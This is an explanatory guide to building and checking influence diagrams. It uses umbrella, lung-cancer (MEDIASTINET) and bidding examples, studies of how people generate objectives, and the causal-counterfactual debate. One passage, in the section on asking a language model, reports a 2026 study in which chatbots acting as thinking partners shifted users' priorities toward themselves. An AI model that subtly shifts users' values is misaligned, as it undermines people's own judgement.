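# How to build and check an influence diagram

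## What an influence diagram is and the steps of building one

An influence diagram is a graph, with numbers attached, that represents a decision whose results are uncertain. It contains the options, the uncertain facts that affect how each option turns out, what the decision maker will know when choosing, and how good or bad each outcome would be. From these, a computer can work out which option is best on average, and a person can do it by hand if the problem is small. Researchers in artificial intelligence often call it a decision network. Real influence diagrams can be large. Examples include one for treating jaundice in newborns at a public hospital in Madrid, mentioned in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011), and MEDIASTINET, which Luque, Díez and Disdier (2016) built for choosing tests and treatment in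 lung cancer.

### Nodes and arrows

Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions* gives the example of a person who is going out and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The person can see a weather forecast but not the coming weather.

```
Weather -----> Forecast
   |              |
   v              v
Utility <----- Umbrella
```

Weather and Forecast are chance nodes, variables that the decision maker does not control. Weather has two states (rain and no rain), and Forecast has three (sunny, cloudy and rainy). Umbrella is a decision node, a choice among listed options (here, taking the umbrella or leaving it). A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow running directly into it, so the parents of Utility are Weather and Umbrella. Utility is a utility node (some authors write "value node"), which holds a number for each combination of its parents' states that measures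 how good the combination is. By convention, analysts draw chance nodes as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds.

All the arrows look alike, but an arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters. The arrow from Weather into Forecast enters a chance node, so it means that the probabilities of the forecasts may depend on the weather. The arrows into Utility mean that the person's satisfaction depends on both the weather and the choice. The arrow from Forecast into Umbrella is an information arrow, which means only that the person knows the forecast when choosing. It does not mean that the forecast causes anyone to take an umbrella, although the name "influence diagram" might suggest that.

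The absent arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. There is no arrow from Weather to Umbrella because the person chooses before seeing the weather. Adding one would mean the person already knows whether it will rain, which would make the forecast useless. There is also no arrow from Umbrella to Weather because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

Shachter points out in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that an arrow means only that two things may be related, while a missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a relation whatever numbers are added later. Shachter's example is a 1956 model of contract bidding, which assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. But the competitors have estimated the value of the same contract, so if they all bid lower, the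 winner has probably overestimated it. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake only in 1971, by which time it had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases. The assumption was hidden in the algebra, but it would have been visible in a graph as a missing arrow.

The arrows must not form a loop, because each node is assigned its probabilities after its parents, and a loop would make that order impossible. Some real processes involve feedback, such as prices and quantities in a market. Shachter handles these by giving each variable a separate node for each period, so that today's price affects tomorrow's quantity, which affects the price the day after.

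### Tables, strategies and expected utility

Each chance node has a probability table, which gives the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Weather has no parents, so its table is a single row. The table for Forecast has one row for rain and one for no rain, and the three probabilities in each row add up to 1. The utility node has a utility table, with one number for each of the four combinations of weather and choice. The decision node has no table at first, and the purpose of solving the diagram is to fill it in.

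The graph is useful partly because the tables, small as they are, fix the probability of everything that could happen. For chance nodes x₁ to xₙ and any given set of decisions d, the joint probability is the product of the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | d) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In the umbrella problem, this product is P(weather) × P(forecast | weather). It does not depend on the choice because no arrow runs from Umbrella into a chance node.

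A policy specifies which option to choose at one decision, for each thing the decision maker might know by then. A strategy is one policy for every decision in the diagram. Poole and Mackworth call these a "decision function" and a "policy", respectively. With three possible forecasts and two options for each, the umbrella problem has 2³ = 8 possible strategies, including bad ones such as taking the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny.

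The expected utility of a strategy s is the average utility it yields, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If s(f) stands for the option that the strategy picks on hearing forecast f, then

EU(s) = Σ P(w) × P(f | w) × u(w, s(f)),

where the sum runs over every combination of weather w and forecast f. The rule of maximum expected utility is to adopt the strategy for which this number is highest.

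Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, give the usual argument for following the rule. Anyone whose beliefs and preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms has a utility function, and the best choice for that person is the one with the highest expected utility. The utilities can reflect a dislike of risk. They grant that some people who examine the axioms do not find them compelling, and that experiments show people persistently departing from the rule. They see these departures as a reason to use the method, much as our weakness at mental arithmetic is a reason to use a calculator. That defence works only for people who accept the axioms on reflection, so the rule is best understood as advice about how to choose consistently rather than a description of how people choose.

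When a diagram has more than one decision, analysts normally make the no-forgetting assumption, which is that whoever makes a later decision remembers all earlier decisions and everything known when they were made. Suppose a doctor sees a patient's symptoms, orders a test, reads the result and then picks a treatment. Under no-forgetting, the parents of the treatment decision are the symptoms, the choice of test and the result. Diagrams often omit the arrows that this assumption implies, so readers have to supply them.

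The no-forgetting assumption makes problems larger, because each remembered item multiplies the situations that a policy must cover. Poole and Mackworth give a fire-alarm problem with only two yes-or-no decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call the fire department. At the first decision, the person knows only whether there has been a report, which allows 4 policies. At the second, there are three yes-or-no items to remember, which gives 8 situations and 2⁸ = 256 policies. The total is 4 × 256 = 1,024 strategies, which is why solution methods avoid comparing strategies one by one. The assumption can also be false, for instance when a surgeon never sees the notes of the doctor who ordered the tests. Lauritzen and Nilsson drop it for such cases in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, using what they call limited memory influence diagrams.

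### Decision trees and Bayesian networks

A decision tree represents the same kind of problem by drawing every possible course of events as a separate path. For the umbrella, it branches on the forecast, then the choice, then the weather, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. The tree also needs the probability of rain given each forecast, but the person building it may know only how often each forecast precedes rain. They would then have to convert the probabilities with Bayes's rule before using the tree, whereas an influence diagram can use them in the form people know them.

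This hardly matters with twelve paths, but the number of paths multiplies with each added variable. Twenty chance variables with two states each give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. If none of those variables has more than three parents, an influence diagram needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities for them. The saving depends on keeping the number of parents small, because a single node with ten two-state parents needs a table of 1,024 rows.

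Decision trees have an advantage over influence diagrams when different choices lead to different sequences of events and decisions. Bielza and colleagues show this with an electricity company that must choose between an advanced nuclear reactor, a conventional one and none, and may first test the advanced design's components. If the company skips the test, it has no result to observe, and if the result is bad, the regulator will not license the advanced reactor. A tree leaves out the impossible branches and has 21 paths. A standard influence diagram needs an artificial test result called "no result" and a huge negative utility to block the forbidden option, and it unfolds into a tree with 144 paths. Bielza and colleagues also report that influence diagrams have spread slowly in medicine, where decision trees dominate. In their 2010 paper *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, they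 add that the reasons remain unclear.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions and utilities added. A Bayesian network has only chance nodes, with the same probability tables and product formula. It can be used to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of rain after a rainy forecast, but it has no options to compare and no utilities to compare them by. Fixing a strategy turns each decision in an influence diagram into another variable that depends on its parents, and the diagram without its utilities is then a Bayesian network.

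### Origins

The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute developed the first influence diagrams in 1973, while working for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The project modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to judge whether the agency should spend more on intelligence there. According to Bielza and colleagues, Miller invented the graphical convention and Howard coined the name. The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, which presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and people without technical training can understand. It circulated as a technical report from 1981, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls the trouble readers took to track down a copy before the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005.

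At first, analysts solved an influence diagram by converting it into a decision tree. Olmsted devised a way to solve the diagram directly, and Shachter published the first such algorithm in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). By then, Bayesian networks were attracting AI researchers' attention. Pearl, who did much to develop these networks, argues in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal account of independence and of efficient inference, and so had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning.

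### The steps

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives a widely taught six-step version of the building procedure, which draws on Lucas (1996).

1. Draw a causal model. List the variables (in medicine, the possible disorders, symptoms, treatments and outcomes) and run arrows from causes to effects.
2. Simplify the model until it holds only what the decision needs.
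3. Fill in the probability tables from data, published studies or expert judgement.
4. Assign utilities to the outcomes.
5. Verify the model against a gold standard, meaning reference answers such as confirmed outcomes or the judgement of an expert panel, and correct it where it fails.
6. Carry out a sensitivity analysis: vary the numbers and see which of them could change the recommendation.

The list begins with causes, leaving out the earlier step of settling what the decision is and which options are open. Korb and Nicholson, in their chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, ask separately which actions are available, which seems safer.

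Henrion and his co-authors call splitting up the work like this "divide and conquer". An expert asked outright which treatment is best has to make one very hard judgement. The procedure replaces it with many easier ones, such as how likely a complication is or how bad an outcome would be, and combines them by calculating expected utility. The result still rests on human judgement, but other people can inspect each piece of it.

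Builders usually have to repeat some of the six steps because, as Bielza and colleagues note, work on choosing variables, relating them or assessing probabilities can reopen the other two. In *Developing a decision-theoretic network for a congenital heart disease*, Peek and Ottenkamp had to go back while they were still drawing the graph. They were modelling a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. Blood usually leaks through it from left to right, but in some late cases it leaks from right to left. Their first network included the signs of both directions of flow. The clinician objected that a patient never shows the two together, so they divided the disorder into stages and reduced the network to a smaller model for each.

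For this reason Korb and Nicholson recommend starting with a small prototype that works from end to end on a representative part of the problem, then extending it in modest steps, with the eventual users trying out each version. They admit that "no one has fully tested such a methodology", so the advice rests on experience in software engineering and on their own case studies. Sensitivity analysis helps to decide what to extend. Henrion and colleagues propose adding a detail only if it is likely to change the recommended decision. Relevance alone is not enough, because almost everything is relevant to something.

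The same thinking suggests when to stop. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, calls a model "requisite" when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem, and says one sign of this is that the people building it stop having new intuitions. In one of Phillips's cases, a British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user, and the board had spent 11 months rejecting any redesign. Phillips drew a decision tree from interviews. When the managing director saw it, he or she remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, and Phillips added that uncertainty. At the next meeting several board members disputed the probabilities and the financial figures, so the group tried out the alternatives on a portable computer. The old product came out ahead only if three changes were made together. No member believed all three, and the board approved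 the redesign. The case is good evidence that a rough model can settle an argument, but weaker evidence that the board chose rightly, since the account is Phillips's own and ends with the vote.

Sometimes the full procedure isn't worth the effort. Korb and Nicholson advise against it for a one-off problem with no data and no later use for the model, for a field with neither experts nor useful data, and for a problem so complex that it may not break into parts. When people need only a prediction and have plenty of data to learn it from, they would use an ordinary machine-learning method instead. Bielza and colleagues estimate that a careful expert interview takes up to thirty minutes per probability. At that rate, the 160 numbers in the twenty-variable diagram above would take 80 hours of an expert's time.

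A model can still help with a one-off problem, as it did for the manufacturer's board. Korb and Nicholson accept that a one-off model may be worth building without all the supporting work. For a single high-stakes decision with a handful of uncertainties, a small diagram with rough numbers and a quick sensitivity analysis may be enough. If the same option comes out best under every set of numbers the participants find plausible, they have little reason to refine the diagram.

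## Defining the decision, the options and the outcomes that matter

Before drawing any nodes, the builder of an influence diagram has to settle who is making the decision, which choices are still open, how far ahead to look and what the decision maker wants. In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) say that a common mistake is to equate decision analysis with making diagrams and trees, because defining the problem is harder. They start by asking what the alternatives are, what information describes them and what value we should use to choose between them.

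A simplified part of MEDIASTINET, the lung-cancer diagram, serves as an example. A patient has lung cancer that surgeons could presumably remove, with no sign of spread to distant organs. A CT scan is positive, so the cancer may have reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. If it has, surgeons generally do not operate, and the patient has chemotherapy and radiation (chemoradiotherapy). If it has not, surgery offers a much longer life. Because the scan can be wrong, the doctor may first take cells from a lymph node with a needle passed through the airway wall, a biopsy called transbronchial needle aspiration (TBNA). The doctor then chooses between surgery and chemoradiotherapy.

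### Whose decision it is and which choices are open

Luque, Díez and Disdier (2016), in *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, built MEDIASTINET from the perspective of the Spanish public health system, with the Ministry of Health as the main decision maker, although a doctor and a patient face this choice in the clinic. The perspective determines which consequences matter. The ministry pays for every biopsy and operation, so it has to consider their prices, while a patient who pays nothing may ignore the prices and care a good deal about an unpleasant test. The model therefore gives a rule for patients of this kind. A model for one particular patient would need that patient's own preferences.

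Analysts often sort related choices into a decision hierarchy with three levels. The top level holds choices they take as given, the middle level holds those the analysis has to settle, and the bottom level holds those that can wait. For the lung patient, the CT scan is at the top because it has already happened, the biopsy and the treatment are in the middle, and what to do if the cancer comes back is at the bottom.

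Sorting choices keeps people from reopening old arguments and from adding details to the diagram that nobody needs yet. A later choice belongs in the diagram only if it affects which option is best now. MEDIASTINET is mainly about which tests to do, but it includes the treatment decision because a test helps the patient only by guiding treatment. People can disagree about how to sort a choice, though. The pneumologist who helped build MEDIASTINET would repeat some tests in certain cases, but the model does not allow this.

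The options at each decision should be things the decision maker could really do, including doing nothing, so skipping the biopsy is an option.

The time horizon must be long enough to include the consequences that differ between options. The harm from the tests lasts about a month, but the choice of treatment affects the rest of the patient's life. A one-month horizon would include the deaths soon after surgery but leave out the years that surgery adds. Luque and colleagues avoid this by measuring quality-adjusted life expectancy.

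### Separating ends from means

An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve through the decision. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a person who wants to learn more. Learning is a means objective if the person wants the knowledge only to earn a higher salary, but a fundamental one if they enjoy knowing the subject.

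The way to tell them apart is to keep asking why an objective is important. Suppose the doctor wants to find out accurately whether the cancer has spread. Why? So as not to operate on people whom surgery won't help. Why does that matter? Because a useless operation can shorten a patient's life or make it worse. The questions stop there, so length and quality of life are fundamental. For the ministry, so is the cost of care. (One could say that money is only a means to treating other patients, but those patients are outside this decision.)

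Only fundamental objectives should go into the utility node. If accurate diagnosis had a score of its own, a correct biopsy result would count twice, once for being correct and again for leading to better treatment, and tests would look more valuable than they are. Means objectives are useful for thinking of options. Someone who writes down "find out whether the cancer has spread" is likely to think of other tests that could show this.

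### Objectives that people leave out

People are bad at listing their own objectives. In one of the 2008 studies, 62 MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28 and marked the ones they had already written down. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them. 71% of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first.

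Another of the studies makes it less likely that the students missed objectives because they were in a hurry, or ticked them just because they sounded sensible on a list. It followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship and gave them a week to think. They still came up with fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked (6.8 out of 14.8). When they rated importance from 1 to 9, the objectives they had missed averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of. The researchers also included an objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. It averaged 2.9, so the students were not just approving everything they saw.

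Keeney found a similar gap among 12 executives at Seagate Software. Even after long interviews and a chance to add to their lists, they had named on average only 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list. This is weaker evidence, because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group and did not each mark the objectives they personally held. Bond and colleagues did not test whether people with longer lists make better choices, but it seems likely, since an objective that nobody lists cannot affect the analysis.

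To find out what helps people think of more objectives, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, then received one of six requests to add more. Five requests began with a warning that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

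| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

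The warning made the biggest difference, and a high target helped further even though students usually fell short of it. Students rated the objectives they added about as important as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28 on the nine-point scale). In a separate experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before starting missed an average of 10.8 of the objectives that mattered to them, against 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples may have fixed their attention on similar items.

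Each person should write a list of objectives alone and then try to double its length. After that, categories such as short-term and long-term objectives can help, and so can other people's lists. Bond and colleagues advise groups to hold their discussion only after every member has written and tried to double their own list.

### Asking a language model

Few decisions come with a master list of objectives, but a language model can produce one in seconds. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, checked how good such lists are. They took six published studies in which experienced analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a public policy, such as how to evacuate large buildings. For each problem they prompted GPT-4o Mini twice, once with a simple request and once with detailed guidance, including an instruction to avoid means objectives. They scored the 12 lists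 from 1 to 7 on nine properties that Keeney had proposed.

The individual objectives were mostly good, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole scored poorly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Most had 20 items, many of them means objectives, and the detailed prompt barely helped. The two lists for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers. Keeney judged both "better than most individuals could create" but neither fit for a serious analysis.

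The results improved when the researchers added techniques for thinking up objectives to the prompt and then had the model revise its list in response to an expert's criticism. On a cybersecurity problem, the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5, and completeness rose from 3 to 4. But this method needs an expert to write the criticism. The scores probably understate what models can do now, because the study used GPT-4o Mini, a small model, and far stronger ones have since appeared. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before they look at the model's list, then merge the two and remove the overlaps by hand.

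Language models can also suggest options. Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, collected 106 requests for advice from Reddit, with about 14 actions suggested by commenters for each. Three small language models proposed many distinct actions that no commenter had suggested, and a manual check of a sample found them useful overall. The models also often missed actions that people had suggested, which is a good reason to combine suggestions from both.

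A model that helps to draw out objectives may also change them a little, which is another reason to write one's own list first. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner" on a choice between personal advancement and commitments to someone close to them. The conversation temporarily shifted their priorities towards themselves, compared with people who only read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

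### Saying exactly what each variable means

Once the objectives are clear, the builder can name the uncertain facts that affect them. Ronald Howard's clarity test checks whether each one is defined precisely enough. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can answer any factual question, even about the future, but has no expertise and cannot interpret what you meant. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could state its value without first asking a question.

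McNamee and Celona give "production costs in 2010" as an example of a variable that is not defined precisely enough. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether to use today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs. A clearer definition would be "the cost of making the product in 2010, in 2010 dollars, excluding depreciation, fixed costs and allocated overheads". With the original wording, two experts might give different probabilities only because they had different costs in mind, and they would appear to disagree about the future.

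In the lung case, "the cancer has spread" also fails because it doesn't specify where. Doctors grade the spread to nearby lymph nodes from N0 (none) to N3. Grades N2 and N3 cover the nodes in the middle of the chest that matter here. "The patient's lymph nodes are at grade N2 or N3 at the time of the CT scan" would pass.

### Choosing states and cut points

The states of a variable must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Cut points between them should fall where the outcome or the best choice changes. In McNamee and Celona's running example, a company called Positronics bids $500,000 for a contract against a rival, Anode. Positronics' staff put a 35% chance on Anode bidding under $500,000, 50% on $500,000 to $700,000 and 15% on anything higher. The cut at $500,000 is essential because Positronics wins only if Anode bids more than that. A state from $400,000 to $600,000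 would include both winning and losing the contract, so no single profit figure could describe it.

The cut at $700,000 makes no difference as long as Positronics sticks to its bid, because it earns $500,000 minus its costs whenever it wins, no matter how high Anode bids. With an average cost of $400,000, the expected profit is 0.65 × $100,000 = $65,000 whether the upper range is one state or two. The cut would matter if Positronics were considering a higher bid.

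Luque and colleagues used the same reasoning to reduce four grades of spread to two states. Surgeons can operate at N0 and N1 but not at N3 or in most N2 cases, so the useful division is between N1 and N2. This is imperfect because it groups the few operable N2 patients with the inoperable ones. Keeping all four grades would have doubled the rows in each test's probability table and required finding out how accurate each test is at each grade.

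### How much to include

Phillips's idea of a requisite model, one just detailed enough to settle the choice, applies to the list of variables too. A builder who is unsure about part of the model can start with a crude stand-in, which Mahoney and Laskey (1996) call a "stub" in *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*. In a military model, they represented a whole terrain database by one two-state variable for whether the ground suited a given activity. They could then test the rest of the model and replace the stub later.

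The simplified lung case has four variables besides its utilities:

| Variable | Kind | States |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the N2 or N3 nodes | Chance | Yes, no |
| Biopsy (TBNA) | Decision | Do it, skip it |
| Biopsy result | Chance | Positive, negative (or no result) |
| Treatment | Decision | Surgery, chemoradiotherapy |

All four variables are essentially binary, but the biopsy result has a third state because the doctor may skip the biopsy. All these patients have a positive CT scan, so the scan needs no node. The states combine in 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, but only 12 are possible, because there is a result exactly when there is a biopsy. By comparison, MEDIASTINET has 186,624 combinations.

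Most of that difference comes from four other tests: a PET scan, two ultrasound examinations from inside the body (one through the airways and one through the gullet), and mediastinoscopy, a minor operation to sample the nodes. The full model also includes the option of not treating, which can safely be left out because it was never the best choice in that model. Leaving out the tests does matter. When Luque and colleagues took costs into account, the best strategy after a positive scan and a negative biopsy was to go on to the airway ultrasound, but in the simplified case the doctor must choose a treatment straight away.

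## Drawing causes, effects and observations

After defining the variables exactly, the builder can draw the arrows between them. The easiest way is to start at the utility node and work backwards. A variable belongs in the diagram only if it affects how good the outcome is, or if observing it gives the decision maker information about something that does.

### Working back from the utility node

In the lung case, the utility combines the patient's quality-adjusted life expectancy with the cost of care. Its parents are the variables that affect it directly: whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, the treatment, and the biopsy, which costs money and occasionally harms the patient. Each gets an arrow into the utility node.

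Whether the patient survives the operation also matters, but it doesn't need a node. Nobody can observe it before choosing the treatment, and it affects only the utility, so the builder can average over it in the utility table. Luque and colleagues do this by multiplying the life expectancy of patients who survive a treatment by the chance of surviving it.

The next step is to ask what directly affects each chance node. The size and type of a tumour affect whether it has spread, but MEDIASTINET includes neither. Its node for cancer in the lymph nodes therefore has no parents, and a single probability covers tumours of every size and type.

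Test results come next, as effects of the things they detect. Cancer in the lymph nodes makes a positive biopsy likely, so the arrow runs from the cancer to the biopsy result, even though the doctor reasons from the result to the cancer. The result also depends on whether the doctor does the biopsy, so another arrow runs from that decision to the result.

The information arrows go in last. Take the decisions in order of time and ask what the doctor has learned by each one. When choosing whether to do the biopsy, the doctor knows the CT result, which is positive for all these patients. When choosing the treatment, the doctor also knows whether there was a biopsy and what it showed. The finished graph looks like this:

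```
Biopsy -------> Biopsy result <------- Cancer in nodes
  |  \                |                       |
  |   \               v                       |
  |    +--------> Treatment                   |
  |                   |                       |
  |                   v                       |
  +--------------> Utility <------------------+
```

Sometimes a test result needs two nodes, one for the finding and one for the report of it, because with a single node the user would have to treat every report as true. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes CHILD, a network for Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where doctors must make a first diagnosis of newborns with heart disease from details given over the telephone. One node stands for thickened muscle in the heart's left ventricle and another for the report of it. The experts estimated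 that reports mention thickening in 5% of babies who don't have it and miss it in 10% of those who do.

### Testing whether an arrow can be left out

A missing arrow is a claim that two variables are independent once certain others are known, so the builder should check it with the expert. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give a procedure that covers every arrow between chance nodes, and every arrow from a decision to a chance node. Put the chance variables in some order, x₁ to xₙ. For each one, ask the expert to pick, from the earlier variables and the decisions D, a set that makes all the rest irrelevant to it. Those become its parents:

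P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, D) = P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

If you already knew a variable's parents and learning another variable would still change your probability for it, the graph needs another arrow.

In MEDIASTINET, the biopsy result needs an arrow from the CT result as well as one from the cancer. Even if we already know that a patient has cancer in the middle lymph nodes, the CT result changes the probability of a positive biopsy, because the scan helps the doctor see where to put the needle. The biopsy's sensitivity, meaning the share of patients with the cancer whose biopsy finds it, is 78% after a positive CT and only 4% after a negative one.

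Without that arrow, the model would have to use one sensitivity for everybody. CT is positive in 55% of patients with this cancer, so the average would be 0.55 × 78% + 0.45 × 4%, or about 45%. The model would then understate the biopsy's sensitivity after a positive scan (78%) and overstate it after a negative one (4%). The simplified case has no CT node, but it still depends on this check, which is why it uses a sensitivity of 78%.

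MEDIASTINET also leaves out some arrows that should probably be there. Luque and colleagues acknowledge that the result of a PET scan can affect the accuracy of the later tests, and that arrows from PET to those tests might lead the model to recommend PET in some situations where it currently doesn't. They left the arrows out because the model would have needed many more probabilities, and finding those would have taken a thorough search of the literature. The omission weakens their conclusion that PET is never worth its cost.

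The order of the variables affects how many arrows the procedure produces. In Shachter's HIV test example, risky behaviour affects whether a person is infected, and the infection and the type of test both affect the test result, which makes three arrows. If the result comes before the infection in the order, the same beliefs need five. One of the added arrows runs from the type of test to the infection, because a positive result means more from a good test. Putting causes before effects usually gives the sparsest graph, and people also find the questions needed to build it easier to answer.

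An observation can also make independent variables dependent. In another of Shachter's examples, a woman visiting a friend starts to sneeze and worries that she has a cold. Then she notices scratches on the furniture. Her friend may have a cat, and she is allergic to cats, so a cold now seems less likely. Before she sneezed, the scratches had nothing to do with whether she had a cold. They became relevant because a cold and a cat allergy can both explain the sneezing. If she saw the cat, the scratches would become irrelevant again.

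In general, information can pass along a path in the graph until someone observes a node on it, which blocks the path. However, a node where two arrows on the path meet, like the sneezing, blocks the path until someone observes it or one of its effects. Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm applies this rule quickly, even on large graphs, so it can list the independences that a draft graph implies. The builder can then put these to the expert in plain words. For CHILD, the builder could ask, "Once you know the state of the lungs and the blood flow through them, does anything except the X-ray report help you predict the chest X-ray?"

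### Which arrows have to be causal

An arrow into a chance node can express relevance without implying causation. Shachter illustrates the difference with a fuel tank that must be full for a mission to succeed and a gauge that shows whether it is. In one graph, arrows run from the tank to the gauge and the mission. In another, they run from the gauge to the tank and from the tank to the mission. Both graphs imply the same independences, so they work equally well for a crew that only reads the gauge. But if somebody can move the needle by hand, the second graph wrongly predicts that pushing it to "full" will fill the tank.

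An influence diagram must represent the causal effects of its decisions. If choosing an option changes the probability of something that matters, a path of arrows must lead from the decision to it. The numbers along that path must be probabilities under intervention, meaning the probabilities if the decision maker chooses the option. These can differ, for example, from the frequencies among past patients who got the same treatment, because their doctors had reasons for choosing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a strict version of the rule, the "causal decision-consequences property", under which everything a decision affects must be downstream of it.

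The other arrows can run either way as long as the numbers match. In the lung case, a builder could reverse the arrow between the cancer and the biopsy result. The cancer node would then also need an arrow from the biopsy decision, because a patient who had no biopsy has a different probability of cancer from one with a positive result. The recommendation would be the same, but a reader might think that the biopsy spreads cancer. The probabilities would also be harder to reuse, because the chance of cancer after a positive biopsy depends on how common the cancer is at each hospital, while the biopsy's sensitivity is more likely to carry over. Most builders therefore draw causal arrows even where they don't have to.

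### The argument over causes and counterfactuals

Heckerman and Shachter think an ordinary influence diagram is good enough for making decisions but not for answering counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under a different choice. For example, someone betting on a fair coin has a one-half chance of winning with either heads or tails, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning, and it correctly represents the bets as equally good. But someone who bet heads and lost would have won by betting tails, and nobody could work that out from this diagram.

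Their remedy is called canonical form. Every chance variable that the decisions can affect must be downstream of a decision and fully determined by its parents. The uncertainty moves into separate nodes that no decision affects. For the bet, this means adding a node for how the coin lands, and for the biopsy, a node for what a biopsy would show if the doctor did one.

Drawing causes and effects is harder when the hidden facts can never be observed. Heckerman and Shachter use the example of deciding whether to keep smoking. There are four kinds of people: those who will get lung cancer either way, those who won't get it either way, those who will get it only if they continue, and those who will get it only if they quit. Once we know which kind a person is, the choice determines the outcome. In general, a decision with a options and c possible outcomes can need up to cᵃ kinds, so four options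 and three outcomes can need up to 81.

Canonical form is useful for answering counterfactual questions, or for finding the value of learning something that the decision itself affects. Shachter gives the example of a patient deciding on a drug for a brain infection. An ordinary diagram can't show the value of knowing in advance whether the patient will recover. That would take an arrow from recovery to the treatment decision, and recovery already depends on the treatment, so the arrows would form a loop.

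The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that most causal questions can be answered without these hidden facts. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) treats a cause as something a decision maker can choose, and an effect as a variable with a probability distribution under each choice. The decision maker needs only those distributions to pick the best option. Suppose a perfect trial found that 20% of people get lung cancer if they continue smoking and 5% if they quit. The share who would get it only if they continued could then be anywhere from 15% to 20%, and no larger trial could narrow this down, since nobody can both continue and quit. But the advice to quit depends only on the 20% and the 5%.

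Dawid adds a "regime indicator" to the graph to connect past data with a new decision. It has one value for each option the decision maker could impose, and another for people choosing as they normally do. If the indicator is connected to the outcome only through the treatment, then patients who got surgery in the ordinary way fare as they would if someone had assigned them to it. This is a strong assumption, and it is visible in the graph. Dawid gives the other arrows no causal meaning beyond the independences they express, so an arrow between two variables might only reflect a common cause.

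Judea Pearl's theory goes furthest in the other direction, making every arrow causal. Each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and all the disturbances are independent. The theory also includes a hypothetical "atomic intervention" for every variable, which sets its value and affects other things only through it. An analyst can then use one graph to predict the effect of setting any variable, including those nobody planned to control when the graph was drawn.

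Heckerman and Shachter object that we must already know the causes to recognise an atomic intervention. Suppose we test whether wealth makes a person happy by giving someone a large sum of money that they know is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, this changes only their wealth. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly. Heckerman and Shachter therefore define causes relative to a particular set of decisions. Pearl's theory and canonical form are otherwise close, but *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) points out that in canonical form the hidden variables may depend on one another. For example, a gene might affect both whether patients take a drug and whether it cures them.

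The dispute continues. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces it to the hidden variables that Pearl adds to make a model deterministic. Pearl assumes they can always be interpreted as something real, while Dawid sees them as metaphysics that no evidence supports. Beckers, and separately Galhotra and Halpern, have recently defined counterfactual probabilities directly for models that keep their randomness. If their approach works, people will be able to ask counterfactual questions without the hidden variables. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) found that some of Dawid's proofs rely on an independence that his framework doesn't allow, though his conclusions still hold.

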